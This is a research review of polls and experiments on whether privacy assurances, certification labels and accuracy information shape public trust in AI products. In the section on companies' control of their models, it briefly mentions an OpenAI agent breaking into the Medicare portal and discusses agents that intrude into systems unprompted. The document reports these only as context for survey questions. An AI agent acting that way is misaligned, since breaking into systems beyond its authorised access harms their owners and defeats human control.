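The European poll comes from People vs Big Tech, a group that opposes a proposed change to EU law that would let companies use personal data for AI without asking first. The group published the results on the day of a protest against that change. In the six countries polled, between 73 and 87 percent of respondents opposed companies training AI on personal data without permission, "even if people can opt out later". Opposition might have been lower if the question had also mentioned possible benefits. The question about trust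 seems more neutral, and a majority in every country still distrusted the companies. Palstra notes that the results are not an EU-wide average, so "most Europeans" in the Euronews headline overstates the findings.

Two American surveys show how much the wording of a trust question matters. In NORC's, 50 percent had at least some trust in the information that AI provides. In Laughlin's, six months later, only 37 percent trusted AI in general "a lot" or "some". Opinion may have soured between the surveys, but the questions and answer options also differed. Laughlin's headline figure of nearly two-thirds of Americans distrusting AI includes the 27 percent of respondents who said they trust it "a little". The order of the answers can also matter, because people who read a list on a screen tend to favour the options near the top, which is why pollsters often shuffle them.

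### Confidence in companies' control of their models

The British public was already wary of AI acting on its own before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. In December 2025, YouGov found that only 18 percent of Britons trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72 percent would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. It found that 52 percent worried more about people and 33 percent more about agents. The first group's worry is only partly about reliability, because an AI system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants, though not what its developer intended.

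The same poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and YouGov found that 24 percent of Britons favoured industry self-regulation as a way to prevent rogue AI. These figures mainly reflect doubts about the people in charge, and someone who distrusts a company's leaders can still believe that its chatbot is usually right.

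YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from 25 September, comes close to asking about control directly, but it also brings in data. It asks whether AI companies can "control their models" and prevent their use to "hack confidential data". A person who answers "not much" may doubt that the companies can keep a model within its limits or keep criminals away from it. The question also seems to be about human hackers, and it is unclear whether it covers an agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

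Low trust in companies probably limits what a privacy promise can achieve. If most people in a country do not believe that technology companies will protect their data, a company's promise may not reassure them about their data, let alone about the accuracy of its product. A certificate from an outside body might be more convincing. But these surveys did not show respondents either one, so they cannot test these ideas.

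### Why a common worry may have little to do with trust

A less common worry can be more strongly linked to distrust of AI than a more common one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 900 worry about their data, 300 worry about AI making errors, and 450 trust AI. If 405 of the 900 who worry about data trust AI, and 45 of the 100 who don't, then the rate is 45 percent in both groups and worrying about data is unrelated to trust. If 30 of the 300 who worry about errors trust AI, and 420 of the other 700, then the rates are 10 percent and 60 percent, so people who worry about errors are much less likely to trust AI. Ranking the concerns by how common they are would put data far ahead and would not show this difference.

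If everyone worried about their data, that worry could not explain why some people trust AI and others do not, but it might still lower everyone's trust. To find out, researchers would have to relieve the worry for a randomly chosen group and see whether that group's trust rose.

People can also share a concern about AI and still trust it. Accuracy is the top concern among British AI users surveyed by YouGov, yet 59 percent of those who use AI more than six times a week trust its output at least somewhat, compared with 24 percent of those who use it less than once a week. NORC found a wider gap in the United States, where 80 percent of daily users and 20 percent of people who never use AI have at least some trust in its information. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who trust AI may also use it more.

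Even a strong link between one worry and distrust may come from a general attitude toward AI. In Laughlin's survey, the balance of expectations about privacy was minus 60 among baby boomers (born from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s) and plus 1 among millennials. People aged 65 and over were about twice as likely as millennials not to trust AI at all. But boomers were pessimistic about 10 of the 11 areas, and millennials were optimistic about all of them. Someone who dislikes AI will probably expect it to harm privacy along with everything else, so their view of privacy may not be why they distrust it.

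The OECD tried to separate such influences. It counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about, then used a regression to relate that number to their views of government. A regression estimates how the result differs with one factor while the other factors in the model stay the same. Confidence that the government will regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the strongest predictor. People who trusted the government with their personal data were also more optimistic, but this link was weaker. The survey did not ask whether people expect AI to give correct results, so the regression cannot compare concerns about data with concerns about errors.

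Part of the link with data also arises because protection of personal data is one of the six outcomes in the total. In this kind of regression, the coefficient for the total is the sum of the coefficients from separate regressions for each outcome. Suppose people who trust the government with their data are 40 percentage points more likely to expect its AI to protect data, and no more likely to expect any of the other five outcomes. The coefficient for the total would be 0.4, even though trust about data had not spread to anything else. That is well above the 0.2 needed for a governance factor to appear in the OECD's chart. Six separate regressions would be more informative. If trust in data handling also predicted confidence in better-tailored services, that would be a possible sign of spillover.

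A trust score may also partly measure privacy, as in some of the studies Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. In it, 53 percent of employees said they trust AI at work. The survey asked both whether people rely on AI's output to inform decisions and whether they are comfortable sharing the information that AI tools need. In some poorer countries, the online sample leaned towards educated city dwellers.

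Suppose a trust score averages those two answers, and an employee gives 3 out of 7 for each. If a new data policy raises her answer on sharing to 5, her score goes up to 4, but she is no more willing to act on what the AI tells her.

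## Do privacy labels raise trust when nothing is known about performance?

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether a label changes what people think of AI. In most experiments with labels for AI products, participants learn nothing about how often the product is right. A favourable label has often raised their trust anyway, though sometimes it has made no difference. None of these experiments combined a privacy label with evidence of accuracy, so none can test whether the label's effect on trust depends on that evidence.

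### The Digital Trust Label

In an early study of this kind, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 adults in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. They used the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, had developed for digital services in general. When a company requests an audit for the label, outside auditors check its product against 35 criteria, and a committee reviews their report. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

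Twelve of the criteria concern security, such as encrypting data in transit, and eight concern data protection. Six come under "fair user interaction", which includes not using people's data to charge them different prices. The other nine come under "reliability", which covers matters such as continuity of service rather than how often the product is right.

Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each case and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the label and rated each AI again, imagining that it had earned the label.

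| Average rating | Before | After | Rise | Rise as a share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 | 16% |

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect when the stakes were high. Ratings did rise by more points when the stakes were high, but they also started lower and had more room to rise. As a share of the distance from the starting rating to 100, the four rises are nearly the same. Hiring is an exception. Willingness to use AI for hiring rose from 36 to 64, or 44 percent of that distance, but only 66 people chose hiring.

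The survey probably exaggerates the label's effect. The same people gave both ratings, and in between they were asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Seventy-one percent said yes, and they may then have felt some pressure to give a higher second rating. No comparison group rated the AI twice without a label, so it is unclear how much of the 9-point rise this explains. The Swiss Digital Initiative contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the cost of the sample, but independent researchers designed and analysed the study.

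Participants also rated the importance of each group of criteria. Security scored 88, data protection 85, fair user interaction 81 and reliability 77. The label's reliability criteria did not include an accuracy figure, so these ratings don't show that people care less about errors than about their data.

Some interviewees worried mostly about data when it came to AI, such as who stores it and who else can see it, and they thought the label dealt with these worries well. But they also wanted a measure of how well the AI performed, which the label lacked. One suggested a criterion, for example that the AI had given the right answer 99 percent of the time rather than 80. Some warned that without such figures a label could even lead to "blind trust". The survey could not test this prediction, because nobody had to accept or reject an AI's answer.

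The word "reliability" may mislead people. Eleven of the 12 interviewees indicated that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only eight did so for reliability. Someone who sees the word but doesn't read the definition could easily take it to mean that the product's answers are correct. Her trust would then rise because she misread the label, not because she inferred accuracy from privacy.

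### The same traffic light for privacy and for trustworthiness

The Digital Trust Label covers more than data protection, so a rise in trust cannot be credited to privacy alone. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels that covered only data security and data privacy, with criteria adapted from the Swiss Digital Initiative. She asked 102 people to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first with no information and then with a label that gave the product a low, middle or high grade. One version of the label showed the grade as a traffic light, and another put it into words. Trust rose with the grade, and anxiety about the product fell.

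A year later, Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, used the same traffic light, but this time it showed how far a product met all seven of the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. The 100 participants read a short description of each criterion. Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell them how the seven combined into one grade, or what a product needed to get a green light. Trust again rose with the grade, as did participants' intention to use the product and the price they would pay for it.

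| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102, average age 27, 63% women | 100, average age 35, 71% men |
| What the label graded | Data security and privacy | Seven criteria combined |
| How products appeared | As icons | As pictures with brand logos, half with a slogan |
| When people rated unlabelled products | Before they saw any labels | In among the labelled products |
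| Trust questions | Four, added up | Two, averaged |
| Trust in unlabelled voice assistants, per question (1 to 5) | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Trust in unlabelled smart fridges, per question (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.54 |

The experiments suggest that people may respond more to a label's grade than to the criteria it covers. A green light for data security is a reason to give a voice assistant a credit card number, but not to expect it to understand what you say. A green light for all seven criteria is some reason to expect both security and accurate understanding, because the Commission's guidelines list accuracy under technical robustness. If people weighed what each label covered, the two labels might have produced different patterns, but the patterns looked much alike. Pfeuffer tentatively suggests that such labels have an impact "irrespective of their exact criteria".

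In the 2026 experiment, half the products carried a slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label, apparently because participants saw them as advertising, whereas they treated the coloured circle as information.

Still, the comparison does not prove that a label's content is unimportant. Pfeuffer recruited the two samples separately rather than randomly assigning people to one meaning of the traffic light or the other, and the samples differed in age and gender. These or other differences between the experiments could have hidden a difference in the labels' effects.

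The trust scales also differed, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. Pfeuffer reports the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are if an effect exists with how likely they are if it doesn't. For the effect of the grade on trust, the factor is about 10^44 in the 2025 experiment and about 10^232 in the 2026 one. Either is more than enough to establish that the grade affected trust. But a Bayes factor depends on the number and consistency of the ratings as well as the size of the effect, so the larger factor does not show that the broader label raised trust more.

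A simpler explanation is that participants may have cared only about their data. Privacy is one of the seven criteria, so both labels covered data and gave such people a reason to respond. Before rating anything, the 2026 participants also read what data such products typically collect, including credit card details for the fridge.

Finally, neither experiment varied the products' performance or measured how accurate people thought the products were, so neither could detect spillover. An older study did find spillover, though it concerned online shops rather than AI. As Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) recount in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the WebTrust seal, which gave shoppers assurance about a shop's business and security practices, also raised their expectations of the quality of the products on sale.

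### Labels for "trustworthy AI"

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring beliefs about performance. They asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. One group saw a certification label for "trustworthy AI" and a separate group did not. The questionnaire measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in the system's ability ("MyJob is competent"), separately from affective trust, which covers its benevolence and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

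The first experiment used a simple label. The second added a label that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the third used only that label. In the third experiment, some participants rated MyJob, while others rated an AI that recommends music.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in cognitive trust | Rise in affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 |
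| Second | 232, recruited in the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Second | The same experiment | With the seven requirements | 2.63 | 1.97 |
| Third | 846, representative of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity | With the seven requirements | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The size of the effect is uncertain. The same simple label on the same imaginary system raised cognitive trust more than twice as much in the second experiment as in the first. The third experiment, which had by far the largest and most representative sample, produced the smallest rise in cognitive trust, even though it used the more detailed label. Its estimate of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale is probably the most reliable.

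A rise in cognitive trust means that people thought the labelled system was more competent, although they had seen no accuracy figure. This is close to the effect we would expect if privacy assurance raised trust in accuracy, but the label certified trustworthiness in general. People who saw technical robustness listed had a fair reason to expect competence, which a label about data alone would not have given them.

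De Almeida and colleagues argue that such labels work mainly through cognitive trust, because they signal competence and reliability. Their results only partly support this. Cognitive trust rose significantly more than affective trust in the second experiment but not in the first, and in the third it rose slightly less. A certificate gives people little reason to think that recruitment software cares about their well-being. Yet affective trust rose about as much as cognitive trust in the first and third experiments, which suggests that the labels improved people's general impression of the system rather than leading them to a specific conclusion about its ability.

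In the second experiment, however, the list of requirements raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, and affective trust by 0.41 points more. This seems to count against the idea that people ignore what a label covers, but the list may also have worked by making the label look more thorough. In Pfeuffer's 2025 experiment, too, written labels produced more trust than traffic lights with the same meaning. Neither research team compared a list of relevant criteria with an equally long list of irrelevant ones, which would show whether people respond to the criteria or just to the detail.

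The third experiment also casts doubt on the claim that labels raise trust more when the stakes are high. Participants clearly saw a decision about a job as more consequential than a music recommendation, yet the label raised trust by similar amounts for both. This is consistent with the Swiss survey after accounting for how much room people had to raise their ratings.

### Products without a label

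In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with a middle grade. Average trust in unlabelled products ranged from 2.41 to 2.70, below the scale's midpoint of 3, so people were not choosing the middle of the scale for lack of information. The pattern also held in the 2026 experiment, which mixed unlabelled products with labelled ones, so it did not depend on rating the unlabelled products first.

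Pfeuffer regards this as a bias because people gave the products a level of trust for which they had no evidence, but an unbiased person could do the same. Suppose she would give a red product a trust score of 1.5, a yellow one 2.5 and a green one 3.5, and thinks an unlabelled product is equally likely to deserve any of the three. Her best guess for the unlabelled product is the average, (1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 3 = 2.5, the same as for a yellow one, though it may be wrong for a particular product.

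Giving unlabelled products 2.5 stops being sensible if companies can choose whether to show their grade. Suppose a third of products deserve each colour, and companies show every green grade, half of the yellow grades and no red grades. Two-thirds of unlabelled products are then red and one-third are yellow, so the best guess falls to (1.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 3, or about 1.8. A shopper who still gave them 2.5 would be trusting them too much. Pfeuffer's participants had no reason to think that a company was hiding a bad grade, so her experiments do not show whether people would make this mistake.

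A voluntary label with only one level, such as the Digital Trust Label, leaves more doubt about products that lack it. Scharowski and colleagues point out that such a product may have failed the audit, or its maker may never have asked for one. People can therefore infer little from a missing label until most good products have one.

A missing label can still lower trust in a product when people have seen a label on another. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues had each participant rate two systems. One group saw a label on one system, and the other group saw no labels. The text for every unlabelled system stated that it had not received a certification label. For the system that neither group saw labelled, cognitive trust averaged 3.92 among people who had seen a label on the other system and 4.21 among those who had seen none. Intention to use it was also lower in the group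 that had seen a label, at 3.03 against 3.32. Affective trust was slightly lower, but not significantly.

De Almeida and colleagues call this a negative spillover, though it passes between products rather than from privacy to accuracy. It also affects how to interpret experiments in which the same people see products with and without labels. Participants who saw a label rated the labelled system 1.14 points higher on cognitive trust than the unlabelled one. About a quarter of that gap arose because they trusted the unlabelled system less than the other group did. If a privacy label became common, part of its apparent benefit might likewise come from reduced trust in products without it, even if those products handled data just as well and made no more mistakes.

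### Experiments in which labels did not raise trust

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, whose trust rose. This makes sense because a seal is only as informative as its issuer is reliable, but people who trust institutions may also be readier to trust AI. Participants most wanted assurance through verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, although they understood verification seals least.

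Tausch and colleagues tested verification in a high-stakes decision. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group learned that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified FinBot's standards and processes. A third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot functioned correctly. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

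| Adviser | Trust before the result (1 to 5) | Average amount invested | Median amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither assurance raised trust in FinBot. The amounts invested were higher with the assurances, especially the median for the verified version, but the differences were not statistically significant. People with the verified FinBot felt they better understood how it worked.

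Certification had no clear effect on trust in FinBot, and the sample was large enough to show that a rise as large as the one in the Swiss survey is unlikely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.1. In the Swiss survey, trust in high-stakes uses rose by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be about 0.25 points on this scale.

One possible reason is that people with the certified FinBot also read that certification did not ensure it functioned correctly. Most labels lack such a warning, and it may have stopped these users from reading too much into the certificate. But the warning cannot explain the result for the verified FinBot, whose users read that its correct functioning was guaranteed. They may not have understood or believed the proof, or the stakes may have felt unreal because none of the money was theirs.

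Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals that labels may raise trust in a product people are unsure about but not in one they already trust enough. This does not easily explain why FinBot's certificate failed where de Almeida and colleagues' label succeeded, because trust without a label appears similar in the two studies. FinBot's trust score was 54 percent of the way up its scale, and cognitive trust in the systems in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment was 55 percent of the way up theirs. The scales use different questions, so this comparison is rough.

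*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found no difference in trust in the AI's ability between people who read about "reliable" AI and people who read about "trustworthy" AI. If people take in what a label covers, "reliable" should do more for that trust. The study gave 478 people a text about guidelines for one or the other, followed by scenarios in which AI helps a driver to plan a route, park or steer. Only two of 13 comparisons showed a difference, with people who read about "trustworthy" AI expecting it to be easier to use and thinking it more benevolent. Chance alone would produce at least one such difference about half the time if the comparisons were independent.

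This fits the idea that people respond to a favourable description without paying much attention to its content. But Dorsch and Deroy had no group that read neither text, so both words may have raised trust in the AI's ability by the same amount, or neither may have raised it at all.

The participants who had FinBot or the human adviser responded far more strongly to results than to assurances from a certificate or a mathematical proof. At the end, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that the adviser had made 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first half rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 and the second half at 3.42. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations. The results had this effect even though participants also read that the market had contributed to them, which made one investment record weak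 evidence of the adviser's skill.

A label might matter most before people have seen a product perform. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* describes this pattern in an online study with 644 participants and an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but these effects weakened once they had used the system. This is thin evidence because it comes from a company's summary of the study.

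## When people can see both privacy and accuracy, which do they choose?

People usually choose accuracy, at least in health care, where researchers have run most of the experiments that vary both. How strongly they prefer it depends on how much privacy and how much accuracy are at stake. Because these experiments tell participants how well the AI performs, they show what people would give up for privacy, but not how much a privacy promise adds to trust when people know nothing about accuracy.

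### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between products with different attributes so that researchers can estimate how much each attribute matters to them. A participant might choose between a tax assistant with strong privacy that answers 80 percent of questions correctly and one with weak privacy that answers 90 percent correctly. She then chooses between several other pairs. The researchers infer how much she values privacy from how much accuracy she gives up for it, instead of asking her directly.

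Their model gives each product a utility, a number for how attractive it is. Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.04 units of utility and strong privacy is worth 0.6. Then

V = 0.04 × accuracy + 0.6 × privacy

where privacy is 1 if it is strong and 0 if it is weak. Strong privacy is worth as much as 0.6 / 0.04 = 15 percentage points of accuracy. The more private assistant has a utility of 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8, and the more accurate one has 3.6.

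People don't always pick the product with the higher utility, because they make slips and care about things the model leaves out. A common version, the conditional logit model, therefore turns the difference in utility into a probability:

Pr(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

With a difference of 0.2, about 55 percent of people choose the more private assistant. If the other assistant answered 95 percent of questions correctly, people would split evenly between the two.

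Researchers often rank the attributes by importance. For each attribute, they divide the difference in utility between its best and worst levels by the sum of these differences for all attributes. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.04 to utility and strong privacy adds 0.6. If the experiment tests accuracy from 80 to 95 percent, accuracy contributes 15 × 0.04 = 0.6, the same as privacy, so each has 50 percent of the importance. If it tests accuracy from 60 to 95 percent instead, accuracy contributes 35 × 0.04 = 1.4, and its share rises to 1.4 / (1.4 + 0.6) = 70 percent. People's preferences are the same in both cases, with strong privacy worth 15 points of accuracy. A researcher could also push privacy down the ranking by testing only small differences in how a company handles data.

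### Health care

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies, the largest collection of such experiments. Nine varied both privacy and effectiveness, a category that includes accuracy.

| Participants | Use of AI | Most important attribute | Least important attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 362 clinicians, Ghana | Decision support | Interaction | Effectiveness |
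| 728 members of the public, Germany | Diagnosing skin cancer | Effectiveness | Privacy |
| 415 members of the public, Australia | Diagnosing sexually transmitted infections | Cost | Presentation format |
| 533 members of the public, Australia | Radiation therapy | Effectiveness | Privacy |
| 802 people eligible for screening, Australia | Breast cancer screening | Effectiveness | Privacy |
| 559 to 592 members of the public in each of four scenarios, Australia | Diagnosing and managing heart disease and depression | Effectiveness | Privacy |
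| 957 members of the public, China | Health chatbots | Effectiveness | Privacy |
| 396 patients, China | General health services | Effectiveness | Explainability |
| 340 patients, United States | Screening for an irregular heartbeat | Governance | Safety |

Effectiveness came first in six of the nine rankings, while privacy came last in five and first in none. The clinicians in Ghana, by contrast, ranked effectiveness last. All but the German study date from 2024 or later.

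In the Chinese chatbot study, people would pay most for "very practical" information, at 11.45 yuan (about $1.62). They would pay only 0.84 yuan ($0.12) to stop the chatbot from collecting background information about them. Practicality is a form of effectiveness, but practical information is not necessarily accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that the levels used for each attribute affect how the attributes rank. In one study they cite, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 percent but time to diagnosis only from 0 to 30 minutes, which may have made speed look less important than it is.

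The breast screening study shows how much these rankings can hide. For *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 to choose between pairs of screening programmes that used AI. The programmes differed in six ways. Applying the importance formula to the average coefficients gives these shares:

| Attribute | From best-liked to least-liked level | Difference in utility | Share |
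|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Helping two specialists, to working alone | 1.15 | 36% |
| Owner of the AI | Department of Health, to an international company | 0.84 | 27% |
| Accuracy | Better than all radiologists, to better than 75% of them | 0.55 | 17% |
| Waiting time for results | 2 days, to 14 days | 0.36 | 11% |
| Training data | Represents all women, to about half of women | 0.23 | 7% |
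| Privacy | Three uses of the woman's data | 0.03 | 1% |

Accuracy came third in this study, although the review lists effectiveness as the study's most important attribute. It came first for the 40 percent of participants whom Pearce and colleagues call "accuracy above all". Another 42 percent were averse to AI, especially AI that works without a human. The remaining 18 percent objected most strongly to an AI owned by an international company. The estimates for this last group are hard to believe, because they imply that its members preferred less accurate AI.

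The range of accuracy was also narrow, since even the worst AI in the experiment beat three-quarters of radiologists. Pearce and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI beats about 62 percent. If the experiment had included AI at that level, and each percentage point had mattered equally, accuracy would have contributed 38 × 0.022 = 0.84 units, as much as ownership. Pearce and colleagues predict that participants with experience of screening would be about 22 percent less likely to attend if a programme introduced AI at that level rather than waiting for AI that beats every radiologist.

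Privacy was the only attribute with no statistically significant effect, on average or in any of the three groups. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect: even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, keeping a woman's data out of research is worth 0.082 units, or less than four points of accuracy. In the most private programme, staff used a woman's data only for her own care. In the others, they might also use it without her name for research or to improve the service or the AI. No programme sold or leaked her data. The result therefore shows that these women hardly minded anonymous reuse of their scans, but it is weak evidence of how they would weigh a real danger to their privacy.

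Worry about data may also have partly influenced people's choice of owner. Avoiding an international company that profits from the AI mattered as much to them as about 38 points of accuracy (0.840 / 0.022), which is more than the whole range the experiment tested. Some may have expected such a company to misuse their scans, but others may have objected to profit in public health care or preferred Australian products, and the experiment can't separate these reasons.

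Official approval can still influence people who know how well an AI performs. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI diagnoses from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. An AI that performed better than a specialist raised the chance of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with an AI that performed worse than a general practitioner. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised it by 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a renowned American hospital. Certification by the local hospital raised it by 7.8 points.

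Trust followed nearly the same pattern. People therefore still cared about approval when they could see how the AI performed, which they would not have done if approval and performance were perfect substitutes. Approval might have mattered even more without the performance information, but Bracic and colleagues always provided it, so they could not test this. They also did not vary privacy.

### Assistants and public services

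Experiments on everyday AI assistants have estimated in detail how much people would pay for privacy, but not for accuracy. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), 1,999 American users of AI assistants chose between subscription plans in June 2026. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou calculates a feature's dollar value by dividing its coefficient by the coefficient for price.

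| Feature of the plan | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued avoiding human review nearly four times as much as avoiding training, although promises not to train are among the most familiar privacy assurances. The value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they did not consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

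Sponsored content was the feature in Zou's experiment most closely related to answer quality. An assistant that recommends tax software because the seller paid for the recommendation has let the user down even if it never reveals her salary. People valued freedom from sponsored answers more than one privacy promise and less than the other, so the results don't support ranking privacy as a whole above or below the assistant's behaviour. Because no plan stated its accuracy, the experiment also doesn't show how many wrong answers a user would tolerate to keep her conversations private.

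Privacy can also come out on top when a study leaves accuracy out. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ethical principles in a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The principles came from published ethics guidelines and did not include accuracy. Privacy, fairness and transparency were generally the most popular, but the largest group of participants, 47 percent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

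In 2020, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed more than 4,500 Americans about COVID-19 apps that warn people who have been near someone infected. Both accuracy and privacy affected how willing people said they were to install one. The two were hard to separate in practice, because an app that recorded people's exact movements might detect more exposures but would also collect more information about them.

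Both also seem to matter in public services. When AI helps to decide applications for things like parking permits, people find it more acceptable if it is highly accurate and if the authority does not share their data. In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An and Zhu (2026) registered an experiment in which participants choose between AI traffic management systems that differ in efficiency, safety and how much data they collect.

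### The missing interaction

None of these studies reports an interaction between privacy and accuracy, so they don't show whether people value privacy more when accuracy is low or high. Pearce and colleagues chose a sample large enough to estimate interactions between pairs of attributes, but they designed the questions to measure each attribute's separate effect and report only those effects. Bracic and colleagues average each attribute's effect over all the others and note that these averages offer no insight into particular combinations.

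Even an interaction of this kind would not test substitution, which is about whether people have any evidence of reliability. A person who reads that an assistant is right 60 percent of the time has such evidence, though unfavourable.

Testing for substitution would require some products whose descriptions omit accuracy. Suppose strong privacy adds 0.6 units when the description gives an accuracy of 90 percent, and 1.0 units when it gives none. Privacy would then be worth more when favourable evidence is missing, as substitution predicts.

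Bracic and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out information, in their case about the AI's training data. Participants preferred an AI trained on data that represented the US population to one whose training data was not described, by 11.9 percentage points. But they liked the AI with no description no better than one trained on data that was disproportionately white, male and wealthy. They may have assumed the worst about the missing information, or they may not have regarded the skewed data as a problem. If people also assume the worst when a company leaves out accuracy, a privacy promise may not be enough to win their trust. In Pfeuffer's label experiments, by contrast, people trusted products without a label about as much as those with a middle grade.

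### When people don't know the risk of a leak

Choice experiments usually present privacy as a fact, but real users rarely know how likely a leak is. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this uncertainty matters, using 610 participants and real money. Each person could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar), or share some personal data with an AI and get a personalised basket worth 35.

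With the personalised basket, participants' data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others learned only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. The data at risk was either demographic (gender, age and income range) or about preferences, such as willingness to take risks. In the neutral groups, people shared demographic data with the AI but faced no risk of a leak. Instead, a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins.

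| Possible cause of the higher price | Chose the AI, known 30% risk | Chose the AI, 10% to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of data about preferences | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

With a 30 percent risk, the AI was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 from the standard basket. Even someone who assumed the worst, a 50 percent risk, could expect 20 coins from the AI. Roughly half the participants still turned it down, even when they faced only a lottery, so many of them probably just disliked gambling.

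A possible leak put people off no more than a lottery did when they knew the exact risk, but it put off considerably more people when they knew only a range. Uncertainty alone can't explain this, because it did not reduce adoption in the lottery group. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have feared the higher end of the range and seen a leak as a betrayal. Participants did report stronger feelings of betrayal about a leak than about an unlucky draw.

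The finding is firmer for demographic data than for preferences. With about 100 people in each group, the 22-point gap between the lottery and a leak of demographic data is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14-point gap for preferences is only just statistically significant, and a rough calculation suggests that it isn't clearly different from the result when the risk was known, which showed no gap.

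An exact figure can therefore encourage people to use an AI even if it describes poor protection. Stating a 30 percent chance of a leak removed the extra reluctance. A privacy assurance might work similarly by settling a question that would otherwise worry people. However, the experiment did not include errors. Participants knew exactly what the personalised basket was worth, whereas the user of a tax assistant is usually unsure of both the risk to her salary data and the quality of the answers.

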